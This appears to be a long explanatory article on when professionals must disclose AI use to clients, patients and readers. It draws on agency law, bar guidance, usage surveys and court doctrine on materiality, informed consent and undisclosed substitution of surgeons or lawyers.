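# When the Use of AI in Professional and Agentic Work Must Be Disclosed

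## Delegation, disclosure and the people affected

Disclosing AI use means telling clients, patients, readers or courts that an AI system did some or all of the work they rely on. Bar associations, legislatures and newspapers have adopted rules that differ on when disclosure is required. An AI agent carries out tasks with several steps and can act along the way, for example by sending messages or making purchases. Agents complicate disclosure because they can finish work, or pass parts of it on, before a person has looked at it.

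A small manufacturer, for example, pays a lawyer to read a forty-page supply agreement before signing it. The lawyer gives the document to an AI agent and asks for a list of risky terms. The agent divides the job among subagents, which are other AI systems. One reads the liability clauses, another checks the termination terms against case law, and a third compares the prices with last year's contract. The agent merges their findings into a memo. The lawyer reads the memo, changes two sentences and sends it to the client on the firm's letterhead, without having read the whole agreement.

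The case is invented, but the tools exist. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research services, describes its CoCounsel Legal as a platform that plans, selects tools, retrieves authorities and adapts mid-task, while the lawyer can watch its reasoning and step in. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that contract review is one of the uses of AI growing at double-digit rates among lawyers.

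Several people have a stake in how that memo was produced, and they need different information. The client wants to know whether the advice reflects a lawyer's judgment, where the confidential agreement went and what the fee paid for. The lawyer needs the agent to report which clauses the subagents read and whether any subagent failed. The supplier on the other side has its prices in the agreement. A bank that later lends against the contract may rely on the memo without having dealt with the lawyer.

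### Principals, subagents and affected parties

Delegation here means handing all or part of a task to another person or an AI system while remaining answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from merely dividing a task, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and so has to assess the risk and monitor the work. The paper's definition normally excludes tasks basic enough for a software subroutine, which would rule out a spell-checker.

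They sort tasks partly by verifiability, meaning how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a formal proof, so the reader has little need to trust its author. Open-ended research is hard to check, so whoever delegates it needs either a worker they trust or expensive oversight. A client who hires a lawyer to read a contract usually cannot check the reading, and so has good reason to care who or what did it.

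The client in the example is a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a professional or an AI agent acts. The classic definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US common law. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The *Restatement* defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions the agent had taken on for the principal. The agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

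These definitions concern persons, so they fit software only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws this analogy using AutoGPT, a rudimentary AI agent that can create other agents to help with a task. It notes that the human principal may know far less about a subagent than the AI agent does. Below, "subagent" means any person or AI system to which an agent passes on part of the work it was given.

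Who counts as the agent and who as the subagent depends on whose perspective one takes. For the client, the lawyer is the agent and the AI system fills the role of a subagent, while the lawyer using the system sees it as the agent and its helpers as the subagents. In both cases, the lawyer is the only human in the chain who can inform the client.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law also governs outsiders who deal with an agent, and that these rules depend on what the outsider knows about the agent's relationship with the principal. The term "affected party" is broader. It covers anyone whose decisions, rights or interests depend on the work, whether or not they commissioned it, such as the bank, a newspaper's readers or the judge who receives a brief. Being affected does not by itself give anyone a right to be told. The supplier, for example, has no obvious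 claim to know how the manufacturer's lawyer reads contracts.

### Telling, asking and labelling

Disclosure means telling an affected party about the use of AI in enough detail for them to act on it. A sentence about "modern technology" in an engagement letter would not qualify, because it is too vague for the client to act on. Informed consent also requires permission from someone who has been told what matters to the decision and who can refuse.

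The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats disclosure and consent differently. A lawyer who intends to use AI "must consider disclosure" to the client, including how the lawyer will use it and its benefits and risks. But the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security. The lawyer also needs informed consent, in writing, to add a profit margin to AI costs. So the lawyer in the example might consider the question and decide that there is no need to tell the client about the AI's part in the reading, yet still need the client's permission to upload the agreement if the vendor could train its models on it.

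Under the Restatement, an agent who seeks the principal's consent to an act that would otherwise breach a duty of loyalty or confidentiality must act in good faith and disclose every material fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The principal may decline to hear the facts. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause letting the firm "use any tool it sees fit" seems unlikely to meet this requirement.

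Labelling attaches a notice to the content itself, such as a line under an article or a footer on the memo. The notice stays with the work, so the bank would see a footer even though nobody at the firm ever spoke to the bank. But the manufacturer would not learn from "prepared with AI assistance" whether the lawyer had read the agreement or where the file had gone, and would have no chance to refuse. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, a study of freelancers and their clients, object to yes-or-no categories, arguing that AI use ranges from light proofreading to generating most of the content.

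### How a duty to disclose arises

Rules create the duty in three main ways. The first is a materiality standard, which requires disclosure if a reasonable person in the affected party's position would likely consider the fact significant to a decision. California's guidance leans this way, giving AI use that "materially affects decision-making processes" as an example of when to disclose. For any use of AI, it also sets a firmer obligation to ensure that the client understands who is providing the legal advice and how the substantive decisions are made. A lawyer who had read only the agent's memo would struggle to meet that obligation without mentioning the agent.

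A materiality standard can cover facts its drafters did not foresee. But the professional is the first to apply it, does so alone, and often has an interest in staying silent. They may not find out whether their judgment was right until there is a dispute.

A fixed-trigger rule requires disclosure whenever a stated event occurs, whether or not the fact is material in that case. For example, the chapter on *Generative Artificial Intelligence* in the Utah Code (2025) requires people who provide services in a regulated occupation to disclose prominently that a customer is interacting with generative AI if the interaction is high-risk. High-risk interactions include those that collect health or financial data, and those that give medical, legal, financial or mental health advice on which someone could reasonably base a significant personal decision. The provider must give the notice aloud at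 the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one.

Both sides can tell fairly easily whether the provider complied with a rule like that, but it misses cases just outside its trigger. The manufacturer deals with a human lawyer and never interacts with the AI agent, so the Utah rule would not apply however much of the review the agent did. The rule also covers only occupations under the state's Department of Commerce, whereas Utah's supreme court governs lawyers. A wider trigger, however, produces unnecessary notices. Utah's first version, in the Utah Code (2024), applied to interactions with generative AI throughout regulated services, and the legislature narrowed it to high-risk interactions a year later.

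Under the same Utah chapter, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer asks, provided the question is "clear and unambiguous". This places very little burden on businesses and informs people who want to know, but someone who doesn't suspect that AI is involved has no reason to ask.

Of the 41 freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 disclosed their use of AI only when a client asked, which was the most common practice, and five raised it themselves. Most of those who kept quiet were not afraid of the client's reaction. In the study, 63.5% of workers believed that clients could identify AI use most of the time from the work alone, and one took a client's silence for "a silent 'yes'". Clients rated their own confidence in spotting it at 3.11 on a five-point scale, and many did not know they had to ask. While 40.7% of clients thought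 disclosure unnecessary, 25.9% expected workers to volunteer the information, and only 8.6% of workers said they would.

A California lawyer must follow a client's instructions restricting AI, so clients with bargaining power can set their own rules. Large companies seem ready to do so. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026) reports a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel and other senior legal staff, in which 82% of general counsel expected their outside firms to track and share their use of AI in client matters. A manufacturer with one contract and no legal department is less likely to think of setting such rules.

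### What agents can do unaided, and who uses AI

California's bar rewrote its 2023 guidance partly because of AI agents. The new text describes systems that can start tasks, choose tools and finish the work without human review or approval. Its examples include revising pleadings over several rounds and preparing discovery responses, which answer an opponent's requests for evidence. Under the new guidance, lawyers must not let such a system file documents or communicate legal advice without meaningful supervision and review.

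The quality of unaided AI work depends on the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and finds that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. In METR's original measurements, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by the time a human needs, doubled every four months. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

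METR tested skills relevant to AI research, so its results apply only loosely to law. Contract review does involve both kinds of work, though. Software can check whether a cited case exists, but deciding whether the manufacturer should accept a liability cap takes judgment, which is probably what the client went to a lawyer for.

Legal benchmarks are starting to cover whole assignments. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) measures whether an agent can produce a complete research answer from primary legal authority, whereas most earlier benchmarks set single questions. It also cites a 2025 finding by Magesh and colleagues that commercial legal AI tools gave fabricated or false information on 17 to 33 percent of queries. That figure is a poor guide to the error rate of today's tools, which are newer than the ones tested.

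Most lawyers now use AI in some form. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360 found that 70% of law firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and 47% use it three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a lower figure, 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Among the Texas users, 63% used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and 30% used the leading specialist product. People who use AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it, so the exact level is uncertain, but both surveys that give an earlier figure show a steep rise.

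Clients hear little about their lawyers' use of AI. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026) reports a survey in the UK and Ireland by Clio, a legal software company, in which 81% of firms said they disclosed AI use at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer bringing it up. Both figures can be accurate, because a firm that has told a single client can say it discloses occasionally, and people forget what was in an engagement letter. In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) reports that four in ten law firm respondents said their firm did not disclose attorneys' AI use on client bills at all.

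In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians had at least one use of AI in place, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Much of the use was for paperwork and reading. 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 28% used it to document visits or billing codes. Fewer used it where a patient might assume the words or judgment were the doctor's own. 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages, about double the 2024 share, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

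Journalists have adopted AI at a similar pace. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by the media company Cision, only a fifth said they do not use AI, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). Use varies by beat. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher) found that 43% of business journalists used AI at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle journalists.

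Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked published articles for AI use rather than relying on surveys, which capture only what people admit to. They ran about 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with a rate of 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Pangram can misclassify any single article and cannot show what the AI contributed to a mixed one, but its measured false-positive rate is well under one percent. The team then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 outlets that published them, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

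## How courts decide that a fact is material

California's guidance leaves lawyers to judge whether their use of AI "materially affects" a decision. Judges have had to define "material" more exactly, most fully in lawsuits by patients whose doctors never mentioned a risk that then came about. These are negligence cases, in which a doctor who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the injury that results. The patient claims that they would have refused the treatment, or chosen another, had they known about the risk. They need not show that the doctor operated badly.

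### From the doctor's standard to the patient's

Until the 1970s, most American courts that had considered what doctors must tell patients required them to disclose what other doctors in the community customarily disclosed. The patient needed a medical witness to prove the custom. English courts used the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors do something different.

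In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., broke with the custom rule. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, recommended a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis, and that he would not tell patients this because it might put them off surgery they needed. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The appeals court ordered a new trial, at which a jury would consider whether a 1% risk of paralysis called for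 a warning.

The court reasoned from the patient's right to decide what happens to their own body. A patient can use that right only with enough information, and usually depends on the doctor for it. The patient's needs therefore determine how much the doctor must say, and the patient needs the information that is material to the decision. The court considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, but thought this would force them to guess what the patient was thinking. It decided instead that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person choosing whether to go ahead in the patient's situation, so far as the doctor is aware of that situation or ought to be.

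The D.C. Circuit also doubted that doctors had a custom about disclosing risks, and warned that courts might mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of staying silent. Under its test, doctors still need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection, or ones the patient has already discovered. They can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without disclosing the risks first, and can withhold information that would itself threaten the patient's well-being. Spence's worry that patients would refuse treatment did not count as such a threat.

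Twenty years later, the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) applied similar reasoning to a much smaller risk. Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised her that an operation on it would improve its appearance and probably restore significant sight. He operated competently, but Whitaker developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and lost her sight in it. The condition occurs in about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an earlier injury like hers. Rogers said it had not occurred to him to mention the risk. Reputable doctors testified that they would not have warned her either, but the court upheld her award of about $808,000.

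The UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck in the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan said that if she raised the risk of a baby dying in labour, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. Lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

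The Scottish courts had ruled against Montgomery partly because they asked whether McLellan should have mentioned the risk of the umbilical cord getting trapped and starving the baby of oxygen, which happens in less than 0.1% of dystocia cases. The UK Supreme Court considered the risk of dystocia itself, an emergency that also endangers the mother and can require traumatic procedures. The size of the undisclosed risk therefore depended on how the judges described what McLellan had left out. A caesarean carried very little risk for either mother or baby, which made the omission harder to defend.

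The justices rejected the Bolam test for advice about risks. They reasoned that doctors are experts on how often a complication occurs, but that how much risk a patient should accept is not a medical question. If the profession set the standard, the law would approve differences between doctors that reflected only how much they respected their patients. The justices acknowledged that some patients would rather trust their doctor, that appointments are short, and that doctors might practise defensively. They also conceded that lawsuits would be harder to predict, but accepted this so that patients could avoid risks they would have refused. A doctor cannot meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature.

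### What this particular patient cares about

Under the Australian definition, which the UK adopted, a risk is material if it meets either of two tests. The first is the reasonable-person test from Washington. The second is met if this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to the risk and the doctor knows or should know that.

Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications, among other things. The day before surgery, she asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it, but she never asked whether an operation on one eye could damage the other. Some medical witnesses thought Rogers would have had to mention sympathetic ophthalmia only if Whitaker had asked that exact question. The High Court of Australia called this view "curious". Whitaker's concern for the eye was plain. The judges thought the first limb of the test might also have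 been met, since any reasonable person with one good eye would worry about losing it in an elective operation.

Under the second limb, people can make a fact material by saying that they care about it, even if most others would not. They do not need to know the right question to ask. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that patients who know least about the risks are the least able to ask about them, and that many feel intimidated by doctors. But a concern does not count under this limb if the patient keeps it private and the doctor has no reason to suspect it.

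### What the profession still decides

Montgomery's case also established that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after going home. His family argued that she should have discussed the drugs with him. Medical experts disagreed about whether to prescribe them in such a case.

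The family lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist. The judges gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers only four reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports that choice, the doctor need not mention the other six. But the doctor must tell the patient about all four, including the three he or she does not recommend, and explain the material risks of each.

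The judges made the same distinction for risks, relying on the Court of Appeal's 2018 decision in Duce v Worcestershire. Medical experts determine which risks a doctor should know about, and the court then decides which of those the doctor should have told the patient about. Mrs Duce, who suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy, lost partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand that risk well enough for a court to require a warning. A duty to disclose material facts is therefore weaker when a practice is new and the profession knows little about its risks.

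McCulloch's family objected that the professional test would weaken the patient's right to choose. The UK Supreme Court replied that their approach would make doctors describe treatments they thought unsuitable, and could lead them to list every option to protect themselves. The court's concern is fair, but the family's objection also has merit, because the ruling allows doctors not to mention a treatment even when they know that other responsible doctors would offer it.

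### Whether disclosure would have changed the decision

To win, a patient must prove more than that a risk was material. The risk must also have come about and caused harm, and the patient must show causation, meaning that a warning would have led to a different decision and so avoided the injury. A fact can be significant to someone without being decisive. The D.C. Circuit refused to limit disclosure to risks that would by themselves make a patient refuse treatment, because two or more smaller risks might do so together.

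Courts differ on how to decide what would have happened if the fact had been disclosed. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it distrusted patients' own answers, which they give after the injury and with hindsight. The UK Supreme Court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done. The best evidence came from McLellan, who had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean and had given this as her reason for staying silent.

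Whitaker had little difficulty meeting this requirement. The High Court of Australia later explained that the trial judge had accepted that she would have refused the operation, and that her anxious questions beforehand supported that finding. Duce failed here as well, because she had insisted on the hysterectomy and the judge found that a warning would not have stopped her. In 2004, in Chester v Afshar, Britain's highest court relaxed the requirement for a patient who might have agreed to the same surgery later, at the same risk. A majority held that the surgeon's failure to warn her of a 1–2% risk had still caused her injury.

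Because of the causation requirement, someone can have a right to information and still receive no compensation for not getting it. Lawsuits therefore enforce the duty to disclose unevenly, and mostly when something has gone badly wrong.

### The reasonable investor

Securities law has a similar test for what companies tell their shareholders. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a company called National had bought 34% of TSC and placed five of its nominees on the board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. The statement asking shareholders to approve the sale did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board.

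A lower court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court set a higher threshold, requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. It was concerned that companies afraid of liability for minor omissions might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The omitted fact must also significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, so a fact shareholders can already find elsewhere may not be material. The Supreme Court sent the case back because none of the omissions was so obviously important that a judge could rule on it without a trial.

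Shareholders do not have to prove that the missing fact would have changed their votes. The court accepted that nobody could determine this with certainty, and it resolved the doubt in the shareholders' favour because management writes the statement. Courts do not resolve doubts about causation in favour of a patient suing a doctor.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) dealt with events that might never happen, in this case a merger. The Court held that the materiality of merger talks depends on how probable the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, while talks were under way, and later announced a merger. Investors who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court rejected the fixed rule, used by some courts, that talks are immaterial until the companies agree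 on the price and structure of the deal. Being bought may be the most important event in a small company's life, so even an uncertain merger can be material.

The court added that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. Basic, however, had made false statements. Materiality determines which facts matter, but the duty to volunteer them must come from another source, such as a statute or a relationship of trust like the one between doctor and patient.

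### Weighing probability against magnitude

Patients face the same trade-off between how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose someone is considering an optional eye operation. One patient in ten gets a bruised eyelid that fades within a week, and one in 14,000 goes blind. Bruising is 1,400 times as likely, but comparing the two harms requires a common scale, such as days of healthy life lost.

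Suppose the patient expects to live another 30 years, or 10,950 days, and counts a day of blindness as worth half a day with sight. Blindness would then mean losing the equivalent of 5,475 days with sight. If the bruise makes each of seven days 2% worse, the loss is 0.14 days. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss.

| Harm | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected loss |
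| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bruised eyelid | 1 in 10 | 0.14 days | 0.014 days |
| Blindness | 1 in 14,000 | 5,475 days | 0.39 days |

The risk of blindness matters about 28 times as much as the risk of bruising. These numbers are invented, and another patient would choose different ones, but the risk of bruising would matter more only if the patient considered blindness equivalent to a loss of fewer than 196 healthy days.

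This calculation ranks the two risks but does not establish that either is material. A patient might accept an expected loss of 0.39 days, or about nine hours, for an operation that could save their life, but might refuse it for a cosmetic one. The UK Supreme Court held that judges cannot reduce materiality to percentages, because it also depends on the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, the benefits of the treatment and the alternatives. Many people would also want to know about a remote chance of blindness, whatever the calculated loss.

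Earlier American rulings show that there is no fixed cut-off. The D.C. Circuit cited one ruling that a doctor had to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss, and another that a doctor was not liable for failing to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. These courts applied different standards to different facts, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### The reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, set out a third test in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. Information is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. The Commission presumes that express claims and information about matters such as health, safety and cost are material. When a seller targets a particular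 group, such as children or the terminally ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. This resembles the second limb of the patient test, but it applies to a group rather than an individual patient.

The Commission can act without finding a consumer who has already suffered harm. Buyers' preferences also do not have to be objectively justified, so a false claim about a trait they prefer can be material even if that trait makes no difference to the product's quality. But under the policy, omitting information is not always deceptive, even if it would have helped consumers.

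### Why facts about the provider fit less easily

The patient test was designed for the risks of a procedure. Medical experts can estimate how often a laminectomy causes paralysis, and a patient who would have refused it and is then paralysed has an obvious injury. The test is harder to apply to facts about the person providing the treatment. A surgeon's inexperience, debts or lack of sleep may change the risk by an amount nobody has measured, and it is hard to say where a list of such facts should end. If the operation succeeds, the patient may have no injury to sue over.

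In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court could connect the surgeon's limited experience to the risk of the operation. Donna Johnson needed surgery on an aneurysm, a bulging blood vessel, at the back of her brain. She asked Richard Kokemoor about his experience, and according to her evidence he said he had performed the operation "dozens" of times. He had operated on that type of aneurysm twice, and never on a large one like hers. He also put the risk of death or serious impairment at 2%. Expert witnesses said that one of the world's best surgeons had reported 10.7% for comparable operations, and that the risk with a surgeon of Kokemoor's experience would be closer to 30%. The operation left Johnson partly paralysed in all four limbs.

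The court held that the jury could hear this evidence because a reasonable person in Johnson's position would have wanted the information before deciding, but it did not require every surgeon to recite comparative statistics. Its reasoning is most persuasive when figures link the surgeon's experience to the outcome and better surgeons are available. Other courts have been less receptive. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a surgeon's experience was irrelevant to informed consent, even though the patient had asked about it. In 2013, Wisconsin's legislature replaced the reasonable-patient standard with one based on what a reasonable physician would disclose.

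In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests, whether research or financial, that may affect their medical judgment. John Moore had leukaemia, and his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde already planned to use the tissue for research and later profited from a patented cell line made from Moore's cells. Moore also travelled from Seattle for years to give samples that he believed were for his own care. Removing the spleen had a medical purpose, so Moore did not have to show that Golde's interest made the operation more dangerous. The court allowed the disclosure claim to proceed but rejected Moore's claim that he still owned the cells.

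Neither decision clearly covers a patient who wants a particular person to do the work. If a substitute is equally skilled and has no conflict of interest, the patient faces no extra risk and receives no biased advice. The consumer test would cover this patient more easily, since the Commission does not require buyers to justify their preferences, but it would usually require a misleading claim, not just silence. Courts have often dealt with undisclosed substitute surgeons under the law of battery, which concerns whom the patient allowed to touch them.

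## When passing work to another person must be disclosed

In civil law, battery is touching someone without their consent. It is a suitable claim for a patient who chose one surgeon and was operated on by another, because the patient does not have to prove that the surgeon was careless or that the operation did harm. Lawyers' ethics rules and the law of agency also deal with work passed to another person. Courts and professional bodies developed these rules for human delegates, well before lawyers could delegate work to an AI agent.

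### The surgeon the patient did not choose

Thomas Perna needed surgery in 1977 to remove kidney stones. By his account, he asked for Michael Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before. The consent form authorised Pirozzi "and his assistants". Pirozzi shared patients with two other urologists. The three usually decided just before an operation who would perform it and did not tell the patient, though they honoured requests for a particular surgeon. Pirozzi was off duty on the day of Perna's operation, and his two partners operated, unaware that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna learned who had operated when complications brought him back to hospital more than three weeks later.

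At the trial in *Perna v. Pirozzi*, the jury asked whether Perna could have a malpractice claim if the wrong doctor had operated but met the usual standard. The judge gave a confused answer, and the jury found for the doctors. In 1983, the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded evidence. It also answered the jury's question. If Perna had agreed to surgery only by Pirozzi, the two partners who operated instead had committed battery, however well they operated, because patients have a right to decide who performs their surgery as well as whether to have it.

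A patient in this position can recover nominal damages, a token sum, even if the operation did no harm. A jury can add compensation for the distress of learning what happened, and sometimes punitive damages. The patient can also claim for injuries the operation caused even if no one was negligent, though a jury might decide that the normal after-effects would have followed whoever operated. The wrong was the unauthorised operation itself, so Perna did not need to claim that the doctors had hidden a risk or that he would have refused the surgery had he known more, and he claimed neither.

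Pirozzi had not touched Perna, so Perna's claim against him was for breaking his agreement and his duty to his patient. The Supreme Court of New Jersey compared this to operating on the wrong part of the body. But it was a malpractice claim, so it could fail if Perna had suffered no damage. The court also said that doctors in a group practice can explain beforehand that any of them may operate, which the patient can accept, and that they can substitute a surgeon in an emergency.

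A later New Jersey case shows how narrow the battery claim is. Walter Starozytnyk was reluctant to have a spinal fusion and said he agreed mainly because his surgeon, Steven Reich, promised that the hospital's chief vascular surgeon would assist. Another vascular surgeon assisted instead. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich* (2005), the state's appeals court assumed that Starozytnyk's account was true and still ruled for Reich. Starozytnyk had consented to Reich operating on him, so Reich had not committed battery, and no evidence linked his injuries to the change of assistant. His psychiatrist had noted his distress about his physical condition but had not mentioned the substitution. Starozytnyk had already dropped his claims against the assisting surgeons, the only people he might have successfully sued for battery.

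### Trainees and overlapping operations

Teaching hospitals need residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to perform surgery. In 1982 the American Medical Association's ethics council said that a surgeon could use residents as assistants. But if the surgeon merely assisted the resident, the resident became the operating surgeon, and the patient had to be told. In 1994 the council relaxed this rule and allowed a surgeon, with the patient's consent, to delegate parts of an operation while scrubbed in and taking part. It required full disclosure, recorded on the consent form, when a resident operated without the surgeon taking part.

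Deborah Belin was a surgical technician at a Baltimore hospital and knew that residents there often did much of the operating. She testified that before her own gallbladder surgery there, she asked her surgeon, Lenox Dingle, to do the cutting himself and he agreed. Dingle denied this. During the operation, he held the organs out of the way while a resident cut. The resident cut the wrong duct, and repairing the damage cost more than $80,000.

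In *Lenox Dingle, M.D. v. Deborah M. Belin* (2000), Maryland's highest court held that if it matters to a patient who performs which part of an operation, the surgeon must discuss it and settle it with them. A surgeon who agrees to a division of work and then departs from it without good cause has not obtained informed consent. The court set this rule in a case where the surgeon, Dingle, had closely supervised the resident who did the cutting. According to the evidence, they agreed on each cut before she made it, and holding back the organs, which Dingle did, was often the harder job. Dingle objected that patients would "choreograph" their operations, but the court answered that surgeons could refuse such terms. Belin, the patient, still lost, because the court took the verdict to mean that the jury had not believed her account of her conversation with Dingle.

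The Court of Appeals of Maryland also discussed a 1968 case in which a mother had engaged two obstetricians who were partners, but a first-year resident delivered her baby because the obstetrician on duty had not yet arrived. The mother was injured, but the jury found that the resident had not been negligent. Because she had arranged for specialist care, a federal appeals court ruled that the obstetricians could still be liable for breach of contract if their greater skill would have avoided the injury.

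Under the American College of Surgeons' 2016 rules, a surgeon must not be responsible for the critical parts of two operations at the same time. Once the critical parts of the first are over, the surgeon may start the second while a qualified practitioner finishes the first, for example by closing the wound, but the patient needs to be informed. The critical parts are those that require essential technical expertise and surgical judgment. The surgeon decides which parts those are, which gives a lot of discretion to someone who may have a full schedule. Relias Media's *Vast Majority of Patients Want to Be Informed of Overlapping Surgery* reports that most patients want to know about the overlap, even though it may let them wait a week for surgery instead of a month.

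### Temporary lawyers and outsourced work

The American Bar Association (ABA), which publishes model ethics rules for US lawyers, addressed temporary lawyers in its Formal Opinion 88-356 of 1988. It reasoned that clients who hire a law firm usually expect several people to work on their case, and so agree to let the firm's staff do the work and see the confidential information they need. A closely supervised temporary lawyer is much like a member of staff, so the firm ordinarily doesn't have to tell the client. But if the temporary lawyer will work without close supervision, the firm must tell the client and get consent, because clients have a right to know who represents them.

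*ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) covers outsourcing, from using a local photocopy shop to having foreign lawyers draft patent applications. The ABA considered this ethical as long as the lawyer remained responsible for competent work. But the 1988 exception had assumed that the firm could discipline or fire the temporary lawyer, and a firm seldom has that control over another company's workers. The lawyer should therefore make "appropriate disclosures" to the client, and needs informed consent before giving these workers confidential information. The opinion also advises lawyers to check references and consider investigating a provider's security, including how it disposes of waste paper.

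Access to confidential information counts in favour of disclosure only if the information leaves the group of people the firm controls. The Virginia State Bar's *revisions to LEO 1850* (2021) treat a research company that writes material for a firm's briefs as outsourcing. They do not raise the same concerns about a lawyer whom the firm regularly hires, directly supervises and gives full access to client information, because that lawyer is effectively part of the firm.

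The rules on fees depend heavily on how the firm bills the work. Under an ABA opinion from 2000, a firm that charges for a contract lawyer's work as legal services may add a profit margin, and need not tell the client what it pays the lawyer, provided the total fee is reasonable. If it bills the work as an expense, it can charge only the actual cost plus associated overhead, unless the client has agreed to more. Downey Law Group's *Law Firm Flexible Staffing* (2018) lists billing as an expense among the circumstances in which a firm should generally tell a client about a temporary lawyer. So the way a firm bills the work can affect whether the client learns that a temporary lawyer did it, even when the total charge is the same.

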